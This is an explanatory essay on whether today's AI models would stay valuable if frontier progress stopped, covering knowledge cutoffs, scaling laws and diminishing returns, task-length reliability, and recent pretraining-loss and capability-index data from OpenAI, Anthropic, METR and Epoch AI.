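# If Frontier AI Models Stopped Improving, How Long Would Existing Models Stay Valuable?

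## The argument and the terms it uses

Large language models are computer programs that answer written requests with text, code and, increasingly, finished office work. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and their developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now replace them several times a year. Some people who follow the industry think these replacements matter less than they seem to. They argue that if progress stopped tomorrow, today's models would keep producing economic value for many years, because web search and attached documents can supply them with current information and because people and firms have only begun to use them.

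The idea drew wide attention in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 fell short of what many had expected and the critic Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". The computer scientist Cal Newport asked at the time, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, whether AI was already about as good as it would be for a while. AI kept improving, and was still doing so in December 2026, so a halt is hypothetical. Considering one helps to separate the value of existing AI from that of any improvements that may follow.

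### What a model knows, and when

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and the arithmetic that uses them to predict how a text continues. Developers set the weights in two stages. During pretraining, a program goes through an enormous body of text token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one), compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The error on one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one in eight gives an error of 2.08, and one in four gives 1.39. The pretraining loss is the average error per token on text outside the training data.

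The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one, largely through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. Anthropic (2026) describes training its current models in the same two steps, with pretraining on large and varied datasets, including text that other models generated, followed by "substantial post-training".

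The developer then copies the weights to its servers and sells access. Customers' use of the model does not alter the weights. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never updates the weights behind a given model name, and an improved version gets a new name. The surrounding software can change, including the misuse filters and the procedure that picks each token from the predicted probabilities, so the model's behaviour may still change a little. A model is frozen when its weights no longer change. Nearly every model customers use today is already frozen in this sense, and a plateau would only mean that no better models follow.

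Knowledge in the weights stops at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing, but it can become less reliable before then. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* explains that the training data for Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran through July 2025, but the model's knowledge was most reliable only through January of that year. A likely reason is that people keep writing about a month's events long after it ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a cutoff of April 30, 2026. A newer model does not necessarily have newer knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, has a cutoff of June 2026, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same month for its successor, Fable 5.2.

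Information from after the cutoff has to reach a model through its context window, which is all the text the model can draw on while it produces a reply, including the reply itself. The window also holds the user's question, any attached documents and any standing instructions from the application. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. The largest Claude models have room for a million tokens, or about 555,000 words by the estimate in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*.

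Search also works through the context window. The model outputs a query instead of an answer, the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the window, and the model continues from the longer text. In the newer versions described in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the model can also write code that filters the results first, so that irrelevant pages don't take up room. Nothing in the window carries over to the next conversation by itself. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that to carry a fact over, the application saves a written note and inserts it at the start of the next conversation.

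### Five premises

Spelled out, the case for long-lived value has five parts:

1. Frontier capability stops rising, or nearly so.
2. Search and context keep a frozen model current.
3. Present abilities suffice for much valuable work.
4. Adoption takes years, so most of that value still lies ahead.
5. Someone can keep earning from it.

A capability plateau is a lasting halt of the kind in premise 1. It could happen because money runs short before researchers run out of ideas. In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) borrows a parable about the Boeing 747. Airliners had been getting faster and larger for years before the 747, and many people expected supersonic travel to follow. Some sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the expense and the noise. Raffel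 cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training costs rise about fivefold a year, and leaked documents that put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion. Two more years at that rate would raise them to about $250 billion.

Governments or developers could also deliberately halt frontier development. Charlie Guthmann (2026) asks in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* what would be lost if they did, and lists what could continue: modest further training of existing models, better software around them, new workflows, and new kinds of company. Further training changes the weights, so a model that receives it is no longer strictly frozen. Still, the list is a useful reminder that other things could keep improving during a plateau.

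Premise 2 is most plausible for facts, since a fact like yesterday's exchange rate fits in a line of text. But even a million tokens of documents may not replace an ability that the model never gained in training. Models can pick up new tasks from instructions and examples in the request, which researchers call in-context learning, but this still relies on abilities already in the weights.

Premises 3 and 4 are in tension, more than their supporters tend to admit. If the models are good enough, there must be another reason firms take so long to use them. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, attributes the delay to organizations rather than the technology, as Fortune (2026) reported. That would leave a large capability overhang, a gap between what existing models can do and what people use them for. But adoption would also be slow if the models were not good enough, for example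 because they fail so often that somebody has to check everything. Since the pace of adoption alone fits both explanations, choosing between them requires looking at how the models perform on the actual work.

Premise 5 is in tension with premise 1. A plateau protects a developer's model from a better successor, but it also gives every rival time to catch up, and a product that many sellers can match usually sells for little more than it costs to supply.

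### Two conclusions that people run together

People often conclude from these premises both that existing models will be valuable for a long time and that further gains matter less. A small invented example shows that these are different claims.

Suppose an accounting office uses frozen model A to draft letters to clients, which saves staff time worth $1,000 a month, or $60,000 over five years. A new model, B, drafts slightly better letters, worth $1,050 a month. The improvement adds $3,000 over five years, a twentieth of what A provides. Judging by letters alone, the office would conclude that A is still valuable and that B adds little. But if B could also reconcile the firm's accounts unattended, which A can't do, it would save another $3,000 a month.

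| | Model A | Model B, letters only | Model B, letters and accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly saving over having no model | $1,000 | $1,050 | $4,050 |
| Monthly gain over A | n/a | $50 | $3,050 |
| Most that A's seller can charge if B costs $200 | n/a | $150 | nothing |

Model A drafts the same letters in all three columns. Its usefulness to the office does not depend on whether a better model exists, so "existing models will be valuable for a long time" does not need premise 1. It also does not imply that further gains matter less. A's value is how much better off the office is with A than with no model, while the value of an improvement is how much better off it is with B than with A, and the office cannot infer one from the other. Premise 3 implies "further gains matter less" only if we add that better models will open up little valuable work beyond what present models already do,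 which is a much stronger claim than that present models do a lot.

Competitive work is a significant exception, because the value of an existing model there depends on whether frontier models improve. A model that finds flaws in software is worth less to a defender once attackers have a better one, and a trading firm using A may lose money to one using B.

Premise 1 matters a great deal for the bottom row of the table, which is about money. If B sells for $200 and the office only writes letters, B leaves it $850 better off each month, so the seller of A can charge at most $150 before the office switches. If B also does the accounts, it leaves the office $3,850 better off, and A could not compete even if it were free. A still writes letters as well as before, so its economic depreciation, the fall in what it can earn, comes entirely from the arrival of something better.

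### Three plateaus and three parties

"Plateau" can refer to pretraining loss, measured ability or usefulness, and any of these can level off while another keeps changing.

Loss is a property of the base model, so it can flatten while post-training still adds ability. In Newport's account, pretraining produced the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4, and developers relied more on post-training once those gains faded. Measured ability means scores on tests, or the length of task a model can finish. It can appear to level off because a test has become too easy and every strong model scores near the top. Usefulness depends on the job as well as the model, so it can stall while ability improves. It can also rise with no change to the model's weights if the software around the model gets better or an office reorganizes its work.

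Raffel's essay is mainly about usefulness stalling. Raffel notes that someone who wants a taco recipe doesn't need a model that can settle open conjectures in mathematics. The essay also retells a story from the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Claude Fable to fix a small fault in a user interface. The model built an entire framework for running the application and taking screenshots of it, and ended up changing two lines. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. Raffel presents these well-chosen examples as anecdotes and doesn't estimate how much work they represent.

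Business theory calls this pattern overshooting. Market leaders keep adding power for their most demanding customers until the product exceeds what ordinary customers can use, and simpler, cheaper products win those ordinary customers. The Christensen Institute's *Are frontier AI models overshooting the Job to Be Done?*, by Chris Selland, applies the idea to AI. Selland's own case was a model to forecast the World Cup, a task that did not need a large frontier model. Overshooting concerns only jobs that customers already have, so in the example above it applies to the letters but not to the accounts.

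AI can also stay valuable to users and firms that build on models, but not to the companies that train them. Suppose the office pays its $200 a month to a software firm, which pays $60 of it to the developer of model A. Of the $1,000 that A produces, the office keeps $800, the software firm $140 before its other costs, and the developer $60 before the cost of running the model. If rival developers then force the price of A down from $60 to $20, the total is still $1,000, but $40 of it goes to the software firm or its customers instead of the developer.

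### Mollick, Moore and Ball

In June 2026 Mollick argued that large change over the next five years or more is already settled, even if development stops. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton at the end of 2025, Mollick had given a longer horizon, saying that development could stop that day and there would still be "10 years of disruption as we figure stuff out". Mollick's reasons were that about a billion people already used the technology, and that organizations would have to rethink their processes before they could use it well. Both horizons are an informed observer's judgement, not a calculation. They also measure disruption rather than value, and an enormous change can still leave many people worse off. Mollick does not conclude that further gains matter less, and said in the Fortune article that how good the models become and how fast "determines everything else".

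Olivia Moore, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in August 2026 that many tasks show diminishing returns from newer models, while new models open up new tasks. In the office example, newer models no longer write much better letters, but they have just become able to do the accounts. One user can therefore truthfully report that the last three releases made no difference, even though those releases were worth a great deal to someone else.

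Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy and has advised the White House on it, objected to this whole line of thought in July 2026. He said people had been calling models good enough since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and had been wrong. That history is strong evidence against the idea that further gains matter less. People judge a model by the jobs they already give it, and they rarely get to find out how valuable a job would be if no model can do it yet. The history is weaker evidence against the idea that existing models would last. GPT-4 always had a successor on the way, so what happened to it cannot show how long people would have kept finding uses for it if it had been the last model.

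## What diminishing returns from scaling means

A common reason for expecting a plateau is that larger training runs yield less and less. The evidence comes from scaling laws, fitted formulas that link a base model's pretraining loss to the resources that went into training it. A scaling law for a single resource has the form

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α

*L* is the pretraining loss, and *N* is the amount of the resource, which can be the number of weights (parameters), the number of training tokens, or the amount of computing power (compute), counted in arithmetic operations. *A*/*N*^α is the part of the loss that more of the resource can remove. The constant *A* sets its overall size, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as *N* grows. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large *N* became, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can reliably predict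 which name will follow "My sister is called".

### Two fits and a correction

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that loss fell smoothly as parameters, data or compute increased, in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5 percent. The paper's formulas had no *E*, the term for loss that scaling cannot remove. The results showed no levelling off at the largest sizes tested, but the paper notes that the loss must flatten before reaching zero.

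Without *E*, halving *L* requires *N*^α to double, so *N* must grow by a factor of 2^(1/α). An exponent of 0.1 means 2^10, or 1,024 times the resources, and an exponent of 0.05 means 2^20, or about a million times. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) makes the same point from Kaplan's graph for compute, where lowering the loss from 6 to 3 takes a millionfold increase.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula with a floor, giving parameters (*N*) and training tokens (*D*) a term each:

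*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

They put *E* at 1.69, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. They concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text used to train them. To show this, they trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

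The fit was faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a published graph and traced the fault to rounded figures and a fitting program that stopped too early. Their corrected values are 1.82 for *E*, 0.35 for α and 0.37 for β.

Putting Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens into the corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.97. Of this, 1.82 is irreducible and only 0.16 is avoidable, so no amount of scaling could halve the total loss. Halving the avoidable part would take about 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so this would take about 49 times the compute and reduce the total loss by only 4 percent.

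Including *E* therefore makes the returns look worse when measured by total loss and better when measured by avoidable loss. It also makes exponents hard to compare, because the same measurements can yield a small exponent with a low floor or a larger one with a higher floor. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the fitted exponent moves from 0.048 to 0.074 depending on the assumed floor. Nobody can measure *E* directly, and the two estimates from Hoffmann's experiments, 1.69 and 1.82, differ by nearly as much as Chinchilla's avoidable loss, so the room left for improvement is uncertain. The formula also gets less accurate the further one extrapolates it. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), its errors grew as the gap in compute widened between the models used for fitting and the models to be predicted.

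### Arguments for a plateau

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that shrinking returns will let cheap models catch up with the best. They imagine two developers who each start with $1,000 to spend on training. One never spends more, while the other raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Each year, hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make each unit of compute go 2.8 times as far. Effective compute, which counts both kinds of improvement, grows about fourfold a year for the small developer and fourteenfold for the large one. Each developer's model has a loss of 1.7 + 1070/*C*^0.155, where *C* is effective compute.

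The table works out what these assumptions imply, with each developer's avoidable loss as a percentage of its starting value.

| Years from start | Small developer | Large developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | less than 0.1 | 1 |

The large developer pulls ahead at first. But both are approaching the same floor of 1.7, and the leader gains less from extra spending as it gets closer. By year ten it is spending over $300 million on training while the other spends $1,000, and the gap has shrunk by more than half. The gap peaks after a little over three years with the exponent used here, but would take about ten years to peak with an exponent near Kaplan's.

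This argument is about cheap new models. The small developer catches up because it trains a new model each year with better hardware and algorithms. A frozen model doesn't benefit from these improvements, so it falls steadily behind both developers' new models. Its only protection may be that, if it is already close to the loss floor, newer models can't achieve a much lower loss.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimate ability by fitting an S-shaped curve that converts loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from anatomy to law. They find the same pattern of divergence followed by convergence, but the leader keeps its advantage for longer if a task needs several correct answers in a row. In the market data they checked in 2025, the best models within a fixed price range were closing in on the overall leaders, while a comparison by number of parameters was inconclusive.

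The paper's own exceptions limit its argument a good deal. The argument covers models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. The paper leaves open whether it holds for reinforcement learning or for training on text that models generate, both of which developers now use heavily. The argument also excludes contests, where a tiny difference in ability can decide who wins.

A second argument is that scaling uses too much energy to be sustainable. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) make this argument in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, citing exponents between 0.05 and 0.10 and the thousandfold increase in resources needed to halve the loss. Critics had objected that the exponents look small only because the fits leave out the floor, *E*. Succi and colleagues reply that including it does not help, because the constant *E* increasingly dominates the total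 loss as training runs grow, so the exponent measured at that scale drifts towards zero.

A theory by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan may explain why the exponent is small. It predicts an exponent of about 4/*d*, where *d* is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the data. More than 40 coordinates would give an exponent below 0.1, and Succi and colleagues suggest that language models work with about 100. If the theory is right, the small exponent comes from the data, and bigger budgets won't change it.

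The reply about the floor is arithmetically correct, but a small exponent on total loss can mean either that a model has very little left to learn or that it is too expensive to improve. A perfect predictor of text, for example, would have a loss of exactly *E* and a measured exponent of zero. Whether the expense is sustainable depends on what the improvement is worth, which the exponent doesn't measure. Succi and colleagues accept that loss has kept falling as models grew, but they argue that progress will plateau when money or energy runs short, much as in Raffel's parable of the 747.

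*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) looks at scores on MMLU-Pro, a newer version of the MMLU test, instead of loss. Shukla drew an S-shaped curve through two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, whose estimated training compute differed by a factor of ten, and used Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 to shape it. The curve levels off near 95 percent. Its slope is about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at the larger model's compute, 3 points at ten times that compute, and less than 1 point at a hundred times. Shukla sums this up as 1 to 2 points per tenfold increase.

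A score that cannot exceed 100 percent has to flatten, even if the model keeps improving. If every tenfold increase in compute halves a model's mistakes, a model that starts at 80 percent will then score 90, 95, 97.5 and 98.75 percent. The gains shrink from 10 points to 1.25, but each increase in compute still halves the number of mistakes that someone has to find and correct.

Shukla's choice of curve also guarantees flattening, since every S-shaped curve has a ceiling. The alternatives that Shukla tried, including the Gompertz and Richards curves, have ceilings too, so their agreement adds little. A straight line might have fitted the same points. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), an S-shaped curve and a straight line both fitted the scores of models during reinforcement learning. Their predictions diverged only beyond the fitted range, and which one predicted later scores better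 varied across training runs and benchmarks. The choice of test matters as well. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares two versions of a public leaderboard. On many tasks in the older version, the best models had similar scores, which suggests that scaling has stopped producing gains, but in the newer version this depended heavily on the task. Shukla's result is good evidence that MMLU-Pro was becoming unable to tell strong models apart, but poor evidence about the models themselves.

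### From small gains to longer tasks

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model can do a job. In Hoffmann's comparison of Chinchilla and Gopher, Chinchilla's loss on ordinary web pages was only 3.5 percent lower (0.667 bits per byte against 0.691), yet it scored more than 7 points higher on the MMLU benchmark. Usefulness may improve even more than benchmark scores do. Forethought notes that financial returns could grow quickly with model quality even while quality grows slowly with compute.

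The clearest mechanism is reliability over many steps. Suppose a task consists of *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p* regardless of the others, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*^*n*. To find the length that the model completes half the time, set *p*^*n* = 0.5 and take logarithms, which gives

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

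When *p* is close to 1, this length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles it. The table applies the formula to the accounting office from the earlier example, assuming a letter to a client takes 5 steps and reconciling the accounts takes 200.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of a correct letter | Chance of correct accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
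| 0.99 | 69 | 95% | 13% |
| 0.995 | 138 | 98% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 99.5% | 82% |

Accuracy per step rises by less than one percentage point from the first row to the last. The letters hardly improve, so an office that only wrote letters would see diminishing returns, but the accounts go from almost always wrong to mostly right. Returns fall again once a job is nearly always done correctly, so the value of further gains depends on how many valuable jobs are slightly longer than those the models can already do reliably.

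*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this derivation to argue that tests made of short questions hide most of the benefit of scaling. The paper then measures how long models can keep going on a deliberately easy task. The model received a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it received a word from the list, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, only the ability to repeat the same step.

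Nearly all the models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns, and the gains from size did not seem to shrink. However, Sinha and colleagues tested at most four sizes from any one model family and chose not to fit a scaling law.

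Models that reason in writing before they answer did far better. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model all the words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed beyond six words. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If the steps were independent, those lengths would correspond to accuracies of about 99.99 and 99.95 percent per step, a difference too small for a short test to detect. Both models are now more than a year old, but the same arithmetic applies to their successors. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and from letting the models write more, so it can't be credited to pretraining alone.

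### Where the steps are not independent

The same experiments show that the assumption of independence is wrong, at least for some models. A model that got every turn right with probability 0.99 would have lasted 69 turns, not 15. Accuracy fell as the run went on, partly because of the model's own mistakes. The more wrong answers Sinha and colleagues planted in the record of earlier turns, the lower accuracy was at turn 100. Larger models handled a long record better, but errors in it still lowered their accuracy. The errors did not affect models trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

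The formula can also underestimate success at real work, because a worker who notices a mistake can often go back and fix it. Sinha and colleagues gave no credit for corrections, and they describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs.

METR, a research organization, tests AI agents on more realistic tasks. It measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that METR's early results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work. Doubling a task's length would then square the chance of success, reducing 50 percent to 25 percent. To succeed 99 percent of the time, an agent would be limited to tasks only about one-seventieth as long as its time horizon.

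In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption that AI agents fail at a constant rate during a task, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had suggested that an agent becomes less likely to fail in each minute as it gets further into a task. But Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length can't establish this. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task but higher for some tasks than others. At long lengths, nearly all the successes come from the easier tasks, so the failure rate appears to decline with length.

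Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open models each did a short and a long version of the same task. Every time, the models were less accurate in the long version on the steps that both versions shared. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists in which the models had to look things up. A step can therefore become harder merely because it is part of a bigger task, so multiplying accuracies from short tests does not reliably predict accuracy on long ones.

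This matters most for work that nobody checks. Ord points out that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but give a twentyfold difference in the length of task an agent can complete 99 percent of the time. Small gains in accuracy can still let agents complete much longer tasks, but the step counts in the table are illustrations, not forecasts.

Returns in task length may also diminish, though more slowly than returns in loss. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) gave sums of up to 500 numbers to five related models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. The chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially with the length of the sum, as the simple formula implies. The length a model could typically handle grew as about the 0.69 power of its parameter count, from 26 numbers for the smallest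 model to 364 for the largest, so doubling that length took about 2.7 times the parameters. This is somewhat at odds with the undiminished gains Sinha and colleagues reported, and both results come from toy problems. In both studies, though, task length increased far more with model size than an exponent of 0.05 or 0.1 on loss would suggest.

### Returns per unit of compute and progress per year

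These formulas relate loss to compute rather than time, so how fast models improve from year to year also depends on how fast developers add compute and how much better they use it. Forethought cites estimates from Epoch AI that compute for frontier training had been rising fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by twelve each year. At that rate, a 1,024-fold increase takes less than three years, so returns that look poor per unit of compute still produce steady annual progress.

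Progress from scaling lasts only as long as effective compute keeps multiplying. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that under diminishing returns, hardware, algorithms and systems must keep doubling in efficiency for scaling to continue, and that no trend as regular as Moore's law yet guarantees those doublings. If budgets stopped growing, all further gains from scaling would have to come from cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

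How much algorithms contribute is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls four- or fivefold a year, but its ranges run from no gain to tenfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and a critic who thinks the true figure may be about a tenth of that. Over eleven years, that is only the difference between 2.5-fold and twofold a year. A more serious doubt is whether some improvements deliver their full benefit only in larger training runs. If so, a halt in spending would slow algorithmic progress too. At twofold a year, with compute held fixed, the 1,024-fold gain that recently took under three years would take ten.

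## Whether frontier capability has levelled off

AI progress had not stopped by late 2026, according to the developers' own measurements. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in late November and early December, and neither company's pretraining loss had flattened. Independent measures of capability were also still rising, about twice as fast as before 2024. Much of the contrary evidence concerns how much models can currently do rather than how fast they are improving.

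### OpenAI's loss curve

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of AI's progress has come from better predictors of text, and that the field's other techniques mainly harness the intelligence those predictors acquire. The post gives the log-perplexity (also called pretraining loss) of 13 OpenAI base models going back to GPT-3.5, a record that developers usually keep secret. OpenAI measured every model on the same set of text from its codebase, and kept that text out of training so that no model could score well from memory.

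overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives several of the values. The last column below converts each one into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token (strictly, the geometric mean, or *e* raised to minus the loss).

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
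| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| 0.76 | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities", which OpenAI expects | about 50% |

The step from 40 to 47 percent looks small compared with what OpenAI says came with it. But nobody knows how to predict abilities from this scale. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so the last row is more a guess than a forecast.

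*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The first falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022. The second begins in February 2026 and falls by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the first rate and between five and six months at the second. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model, so the result does not depend on it. But the second line covers only about nine months of releases, and the ratio is imprecise. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted.

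The first line also includes a long period when loss barely fell. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 from almost three years earlier. Most of the fall in the first line must therefore have come between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People who said in 2025 that pretraining had stalled were right about most of OpenAI's base models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, whose loss was close to that of GPT-5.5 fourteen months later. Part of the drop in 2026 therefore only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached with a bigger model. GPT-6.2 then reached a much lower loss.

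### How far to trust the bend

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. The small size is less of a problem for comparing models, because all 13 were tested on the same text, so an unusually hard file would have worsened all their results. It is a bigger problem if the text is unrepresentative.

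A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may have distorted the chart. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, OpenAI switched to one called o200k with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for the switch. Because o200k has a larger vocabulary, it cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens. If two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 900, the one that cuts it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, and the one that cuts it into 950 has a loss of about 0.95. An uncorrected switch would have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the years before 2026 look flatter than they were. It can't explain the large fall in loss afterwards, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

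The choice of text could have exaggerated the recent fall instead. Developers have put much of their effort into programming, and a base model trained on a larger share of code should get better at predicting OpenAI's codebase even if it gets no better at contracts or novels. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the chart as proof that pretraining had not run out, but also mentions the amount of code in the training mix as one of the dull adjustments that may still bring gains. The same measurement on ordinary prose would show how much of the bend is due to code. Raschka would also like to see loss plotted against training compute, which would show whether OpenAI got more out of each unit of compute or just used more of it.

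The most interesting objection comes from gw (2026), who accepts the numbers but disputes what they mean. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw argues that public information already explains most of the jump. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model code-named Spud followed around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, the company had fixed its problems, had a backlog of ordinary improvements to apply, and had more compute than its earlier base models had used, so it could quickly train a few successively larger models. The timing fits, since Spud and GPT-6.2 were probably five to six months apart and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. gw presents this as the explanation that other accounts have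 to beat, but does not claim to know that it is what happened.

If gw is right, the steep line is a one-time catch-up and should not be extended into 2027. Pachocki, by contrast, expects that a similar rush of pretraining advances could come as soon as that year. The catch-up explanation is also a problem for the plateau argument, because it means that almost three flat years at the best-known AI company came from trouble carrying out its plans, even though they could have looked exactly like a natural limit from outside.

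### Anthropic's curve, and a bend that ability lacks

Anthropic responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes the company's own loss curve. (Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper.) That curve also falls over time. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers think that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept declining in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different text, so the curves can't show whose base models are better. Their shapes can still be compared, and they lend gw some support, because Anthropic didn't have the lost years and its curve has no sharp corner. But if both companies' losses fell faster in 2026, catching up cannot fully explain OpenAI's improvement.

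Kaplan's main reservation about loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which produced large gains in ability with almost no change in loss. Loss could also keep falling while the models people use stopped getting more capable, so a falling curve does not by itself rule out a plateau in ability.

On December 5, METR researchers published a short note on the mismatch, which Techkoll describes. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index of ability bends in early 2026 the way OpenAI's loss does. The researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance by reasoning at length before they answer. This skill raises benchmark scores, but pretraining loss does not measure it. If earlier OpenAI models improved mostly in that skill and recent ones mostly in prediction, ability could have risen steadily throughout. METR presents this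 as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

### Ability on a common scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks of different difficulty, so it can go on separating strong models after any one test has become too easy for them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) spells out the statistical idea for a companion index of mathematics that uses a matching scale. Each model *i* has an ability θ, and each question *j* has a difficulty *b* and a sharpness *a*, which is how strongly success on it depends on ability. The chance of a correct answer is

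*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

If *a* = 1, a model whose ability is 4 units above the difficulty of an easy question answers it correctly 98 percent of the time. A model 2 units stronger gets 99.8 percent, so the question barely separates them. On a question 4 units harder, the first model scores 50 percent and the second 88. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once, and models that took both easy and hard tests allow it to place those tests on the same scale. Epoch set the units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A point therefore doesn't correspond to any amount of work done, and ten points near the top need not be worth the same as ten near the bottom.

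Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before, with growth speeding up in April 2024. Another Epoch AI analysis separates models trained to reason in writing before they answer from other models. After OpenAI released the first of these reasoning models in September 2024, the best score among them rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 among other models. The table below lists some of the record-holders in Epoch AI's data and the rate of improvement from each to the next.

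| Model | Release | ECI | Points a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | n/a |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 15 |
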